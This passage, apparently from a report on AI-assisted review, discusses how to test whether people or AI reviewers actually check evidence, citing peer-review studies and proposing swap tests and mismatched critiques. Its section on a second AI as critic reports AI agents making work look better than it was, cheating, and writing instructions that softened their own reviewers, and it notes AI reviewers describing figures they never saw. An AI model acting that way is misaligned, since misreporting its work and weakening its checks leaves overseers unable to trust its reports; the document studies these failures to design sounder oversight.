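| Reads closely but shares the AI's blind spots | 684 | 72 | 90% |

An auditor who ignored the AI would credit the person who signs everything with a discrimination of 50 points, even though all of it comes from the AI. The person who shares the AI's blind spots does review the work, but adds almost nothing to the AI's review.

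### When the AI summarises

If a person reads only an AI's summary, the review is nominal with respect to anything the summary omits, however carefully the person reads.

When a person reviews a report through an AI summary, an investigator can test whether the verdict depends on the report by changing the control score in the full text and having the AI summarise it again. The investigator then checks whether the new summary reflects the change and whether the verdict changes. If the summaries reflect 60% of such changes and the person reacts to 80% of those, the verdict responds to only 48% of all the changes. An investigator who altered the summaries directly would measure 80% and miss the larger problem, which is that the summaries omit 40% of the changes.

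AI systems lose findings when they condense them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system that reviewed papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Five stages looked for faults in a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and later stages combined the findings into one review. When the researchers planted flaws in published papers, the significance stage caught 53% of the significance flaws, while the final reviews mentioned 45% of them.

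The ICML experiment is the closest thing to a trial of AI help with reading. Kim and colleagues found that allowing such help barely changed scores or acceptances. This suggests that it doesn't make reviewers more lenient overall, but similar averages could hide changes that cancel out across papers. Reviewers allowed this help still had to read the whole body of the paper, and 36.5% of those surveyed admitted using AI in at least one way that the rule prohibited.

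### When the AI criticises and a person decides

Here the person's job is to work out which criticisms are right and whether they are serious enough to reject the report. An investigator can measure this by showing some reviewers the AI's critique, withholding it from others, and giving a third group an equally severe critique written for a different report. For reports in which the AI has found a serious flaw, the approval rates might look like this:

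| Reviewer | AI's critique of this report | No critique | Critique of another report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the critique against the report | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Believes any critique | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Ignores critiques | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Without the mismatched critique, the credulous reviewer would look best, because a real critique lowers that reviewer's approval rate by 70 points and the careful reviewer's by only 40. The reviewer who ignores critiques might be reading the report closely or not at all, and a swap test on the report itself can help show which.

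The borrowed critique has to be wrong about the report it accompanies, so it can't consist of generic comments. The investigator should also attach some favourable borrowed critiques to flawed reports, because wrongly approving a safety conclusion is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

At AAAI-26, every paper in full review got one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Perhaps the human reviewers had already found the main problems, the AI's points were minor, or people had already made up their minds. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and there was no comparison group of papers without an AI review.

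### When the AI decides and a person signs

A signature can still provide authority and someone to hold responsible. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) argues that an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, even if AI reviews help authors more than human ones do. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but doing so makes a conclusion more likely to be sound only if accountability leads that person to check something.

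A simple test is to reverse the AI's recommendation on a few reports and leave its critique unchanged. The critique might explain why the control score undermines the conclusion, for example, while the last line recommends approval. Anyone who signs off on such a report has not read the critique, let alone the report.

Counting how often the person overrules the AI is much less informative, for the same reason that approval rates are. An organisation should have experts check a random sample of the overruled verdicts. If a person overruled the AI 20 times in 500 reports and experts sided with the AI in 15 of those cases, the person made the decisions worse overall.

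### Whether AI reviewers check the evidence

If the person only signs, the review's value depends on whether the AI reviewer responds to the evidence. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference after the models' training cutoff. The models wrote 9,900 reviews under different conditions.

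Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, one edit reversed a trend by changing the text to say that accuracy "degrades with depth", while the tables still showed that it improved. With an ordinary request for a review, the two models caught 12.1% of the errors and none of the reversed trends. When also told to cross-check the numbers and figures, they caught 22.2% of the errors.

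The models' scores are more worrying than the errors they missed. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models saw only the text, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Human scores partly reflect how interesting a paper is, but a score that is nearly the same for the best and worst papers is close to nominal, whatever it is meant to measure.

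Half of the text-only reviews also described figures that the models had not received, although the instructions were to write "not assessable". But the models gave similar scores whether the authors' institutions were famous, obscure or hidden.

Alharbi then made one of the models the editor and gave it the reviews and the full manuscript. Its decisions exactly matched a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. From the decisions alone, the editor appeared to be simply approving the reviewers' average.

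Both models were old by August 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. In an October study, *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four current models 200 articles from leading journals to review and found the opposite bias. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for every article, which makes its recommendations as uninformative as approving everything. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

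An AI reviewer can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. *BadScientist*, an October 2025 study, tested the models of the time on fabricated papers and found that they often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. In such cases, the written review reflects the evidence better than the verdict does, so an organisation should test both.

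### A second AI as critic

In Redwood Research's April 2026 account of misaligned behaviour in current models, Ryan Greenblatt found that the models' ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it, especially where the work was hard to check. He often thought a project was going well and later discovered that the AI had achieved much less than it seemed.

Asking a separate copy of the model for a critical review helped. When he told it not to trust existing write-ups, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward cases. But he kept running into four problems:

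- Agents that commissioned their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced a gentler review.
- Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when it had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- Reviewers' ratings could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less and looked better.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for.

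These are one researcher's impressions, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work. He expected something similar to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. Most of the conclusions considered here come from tasks of that kind.

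His experience suggests that the organisation should write the AI reviewer's instructions itself, and give it the logs and data before the author's account of them. The organisation can also test for this gullibility directly by giving the reviewer two reports with the same results and conclusion, one in plain language and the other with a long list of supposedly completed checks. If the reviewer prefers the second, it is responding to presentation. The listed checks must not add real evidence, or the preference would be justified.

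### Scientists who judged each criticism

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers as critics comes from subject experts who examined one criticism at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents, which could search the web and open the papers' code.

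The scientists worked in the papers' subfields and spent 469 hours on 109 sets of judgements, or a little over four hours per set. For each criticism, they decided whether it was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence:

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Paper's lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
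| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer on each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's overall lead over the best human was statistically significant.

A limit of five criticisms per AI review complicates the comparison, because it gave the agents a reason to submit only their best. Human reviews contained 8.8 on average. The top-rated humans produced 544 fully successful criticisms and GPT-5.2 produced 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists had approved it. An author who got the human review would probably have had more useful points, but also more weak ones to sort through.

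The scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing material that CERN normally keeps internal. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI had described something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction with an equation. However, the agents also opened source code that human reviewers rarely have time to read, and sometimes found bugs in it.

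Even these judges' ratings can't be treated as ground truth. Two scientists assessing the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time about whether it was correct, but they would often have agreed by chance because they judged most criticisms correct. Corrected for chance, their agreement was low (κ = 0.28).

### Reviews that people preferred

The AI system at the AAAI-26 conference reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than a dollar each. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. People rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

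Authors supplied just over half of the responses and liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. They knew their papers best, so they could easily recognise a misreading. But they also had an interest in the outcome. Authors in the NeurIPS study rated reviews more highly when these recommended acceptance, so the AI reviews had an advantage over human reviews that recommended rejection, because they contained no score or recommendation. Answering was voluntary, and authors returned 575 responses about AI reviews and 2,500 about human ones.

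The most frequent complaint in written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. The final reviews also caught fewer of the planted flaws affecting significance (45%) than of those affecting correctness (76%). *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in finance for GPT-4o, an older model. The model's scores for correctness and exposition helped predict which papers leading journals would publish, but its scores for originality and significance did not improve the prediction.

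For ordinary papers, it is sensible to let AI check the details and leave the big picture to people. For an alignment conclusion, the big picture includes whether the result of an honesty test is evidence of honesty elsewhere, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement on this to be systematically wrong. This division gives people the part that AI does badly, but they may not do it well either.

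King and Worthington (2026) report the most favourable result for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, an October working paper from Harvard. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve drafts. Former journal editors said its reviews were among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews in 134 pairs, reading each pair in both orders. It chose the AI review both times in 132 pairs, and its choice changed with the order in the other two.

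GPT-5.5 made this overall comparison from the reviews alone, according to King and Worthington. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that in a later check, when GPT-5.5 was also given the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. Three former editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, without knowing that an AI had written it. But they had not read the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). They could tell whether a criticism was clear and constructive, but often not whether it was true, so a confident paragraph about a figure that the reviewer never saw might have impressed them.

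Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. He also repeats a complaint that a language model generated the comparison criteria, although Dolan describes them as seven areas that rapidPeer already used.

Length and polish don't seem to explain the result. Turner notes that the AI reviews were still preferred when compared with human reviews of similar length, and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. In a separate audit, assessors checked individual claims against the manuscripts. They found the claim to be wrong in about 5% of assessments for AI reviews and 16% for human reviews. The audit is better evidence of scrutiny than the preferences are, but it didn't count missed flaws, so a reviewer could make only true statements and still overlook the reason a paper's conclusion fails.

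The peer reviewers were trying to help authors revise, not to decide whether a conclusion could be relied on. The study therefore supports using AI to critique work much more than using it to approve work.

### How alike AI reviewers are

If AI criticism is good enough, an organisation might replace a panel of people with a panel of models, but the models may all miss the same flaws. If two reviewers each miss 40% of serious flaws, 16% will get past both when their misses are independent, and 40% when their misses are identical.

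Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, and counted a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of it. About 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Some of this gap arises because the human reviews were longer, and longer lists produce many more pairs that could fail to match. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives a fairer comparison. On average, each AI criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review and each human criticism had roughly 0.3 in another person's, so the AI reviewers were still about three times as alike.

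Two reviewers may make the same criticism because they found the same real flaw, so matching criticisms aren't necessarily shared errors. But the scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviews that human reviewers did not share, so some of the errors are probably common to the models. Hamroun's four models disagreed widely about verdicts, but this doesn't show that they checked the articles independently. They could have found the same problems and differed only in how severely they rated them.

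Replacing one human reviewer with an AI only slightly reduced the variety of criticisms, because AI and human criticisms matched only 5% of the time. That advantage could disappear if the remaining people read the AI's review before writing their own. In the economics working paper *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may copy its mistakes and share its blind spots, and that giving it to only one of them can work better. He suggests randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much reviewers disagree, which doesn't require knowing which papers are good. Less disagreement could also mean that the assessment corrected both reviewers. Including a few mismatched critiques would help show whether they were checking it or copying it.

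The new Alignment journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI report doesn't anchor their judgement. This order would also produce two verdicts from each reviewer. The first can be compared with other reviewers' verdicts or put through a swap test, and any change in the second shows what the AI contributed. Gans warns that even a report that arrives later can influence where reviewers direct their effort, if they have been told beforehand what the AI will cover. An organisation that wants an uninfluenced first verdict therefore shouldn't announce this.
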